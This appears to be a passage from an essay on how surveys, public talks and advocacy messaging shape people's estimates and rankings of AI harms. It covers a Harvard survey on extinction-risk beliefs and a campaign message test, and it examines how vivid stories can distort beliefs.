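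Information should have its clearest effect when a question about AI is a choice between actions. Suppose Leo wants to use less water and is deciding whether to give up chatbots or beef. Learning that beef takes far more water should settle the choice. He could then stop avoiding chatbots and still hold the same view on whether fraud or water use is AI's worse effect on his town.

### A talk about extinction

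Nobody appears to have published a study that corrected a belief about one AI harm and then measured how people ranked the others. Hoes and Gilardi varied which headlines people read but corrected nothing. Gilardi still concludes, in the University of Zurich summary of their work, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". A study that did test a correction would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 15% in the share of people who put water among their top three AI harms.

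The closest research on AI measures how people respond to an argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

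Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from a list of ranges, and these figures are midpoints, so the median moved one step, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

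People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. That doesn't show their answers were accurate, because an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right.

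Respondents also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. But these answers can't show whether people reordered their priorities among AI harms, because the survey covered no AI harm besides extinction. A person can agree that extinction belongs alongside pandemics and still think that job losses deserve attention first.

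The design has further weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The study had no control group, so some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard the speaker's case and sensed which answers he hoped for. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose arguments they were testing.

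It is also unclear whether the talk made anyone's estimate more accurate. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question that did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The audience's estimate started above the researchers' and rose, which made it less accurate if the researchers are right and more accurate if Soares is. No measurement can settle which is right, so the event shows that an argument can change people's estimates, but not whether the change was an improvement.

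Changes in what people mention unprompted raise the same difficulty. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) describes repeated surveys in which about 300 Americans listed the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey. The last increase is larger than chance would usually produce. The organization, which campaigns on the issue, suspects that rapid progress in AI and heavy media coverage caused the increase. Because each person could list only three events, people who added AI may have dropped another danger even if they still worried about it.

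### Persuading people and correcting them

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* was designed for campaigners who want the public to demand laws on AI, which is a different aim from that of researchers who want people's estimates to be right. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from 18. Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction.

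The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message, in which a person says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

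The test measured what people found compelling, which may not predict what they do. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Based on these results, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends leading with concrete harms, in the hope of winning laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability that would also reduce larger risks. It recommends vivid cases, such as the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, and says they help draw attention to AI "regardless of how common they may be". It also says such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be.

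That is a candid description of the availability heuristic as a campaign tool, but a message that makes people worry more, or even act more, does not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. Suppose an AI harm has 50 known victims a year, and Maria thinks there are 10 while Leo thinks there are 200. A vivid story that doubles both estimates makes Maria's more accurate and Leo's less accurate. An accurate figure that moves each estimate halfway to 50 improves both.

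| Person | Estimate before | After the vivid story | After the accurate figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Leo | 200 | 400 | 125 |

The story makes Maria's estimate more accurate and Leo's much less accurate. A campaign that measured only concern would count both as successes. The accurate figure improves both estimates but would lower Leo's concern, which a campaign might count as a failure.

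Campaigners can reply that a story need not mislead anyone. The teenagers' deaths happened, and a parent may reasonably want safeguards even if such deaths are very rare. Friedman's survey supports this: people gave high priority to dangers they knew were rare when they thought the victims deserved better. In terms of the formula, a campaign can honestly raise the weight people give a harm, and it creates a misperception only if it also raises their estimate of the harm's size above what the evidence supports.

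*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also describes how the strategy could fail to achieve its own goals. Laws might stop at parental controls for chatbots, or opponents might dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic, which would be easier if the public overestimated how common the harm was.

The objection is weakest for harms the public overlooks, because a vivid story would move estimates in the right direction. But campaigners who choose the messages people find most compelling will seldom pick those harms. If AI researchers are right that the public underestimates how often AI will favor some groups over others, a campaign could do some good by making that discrimination vivid. Yet inequality was one of the three weakest themes in the message test, so a campaign that followed the results would spend its money on jobs and children, which already worry most people.
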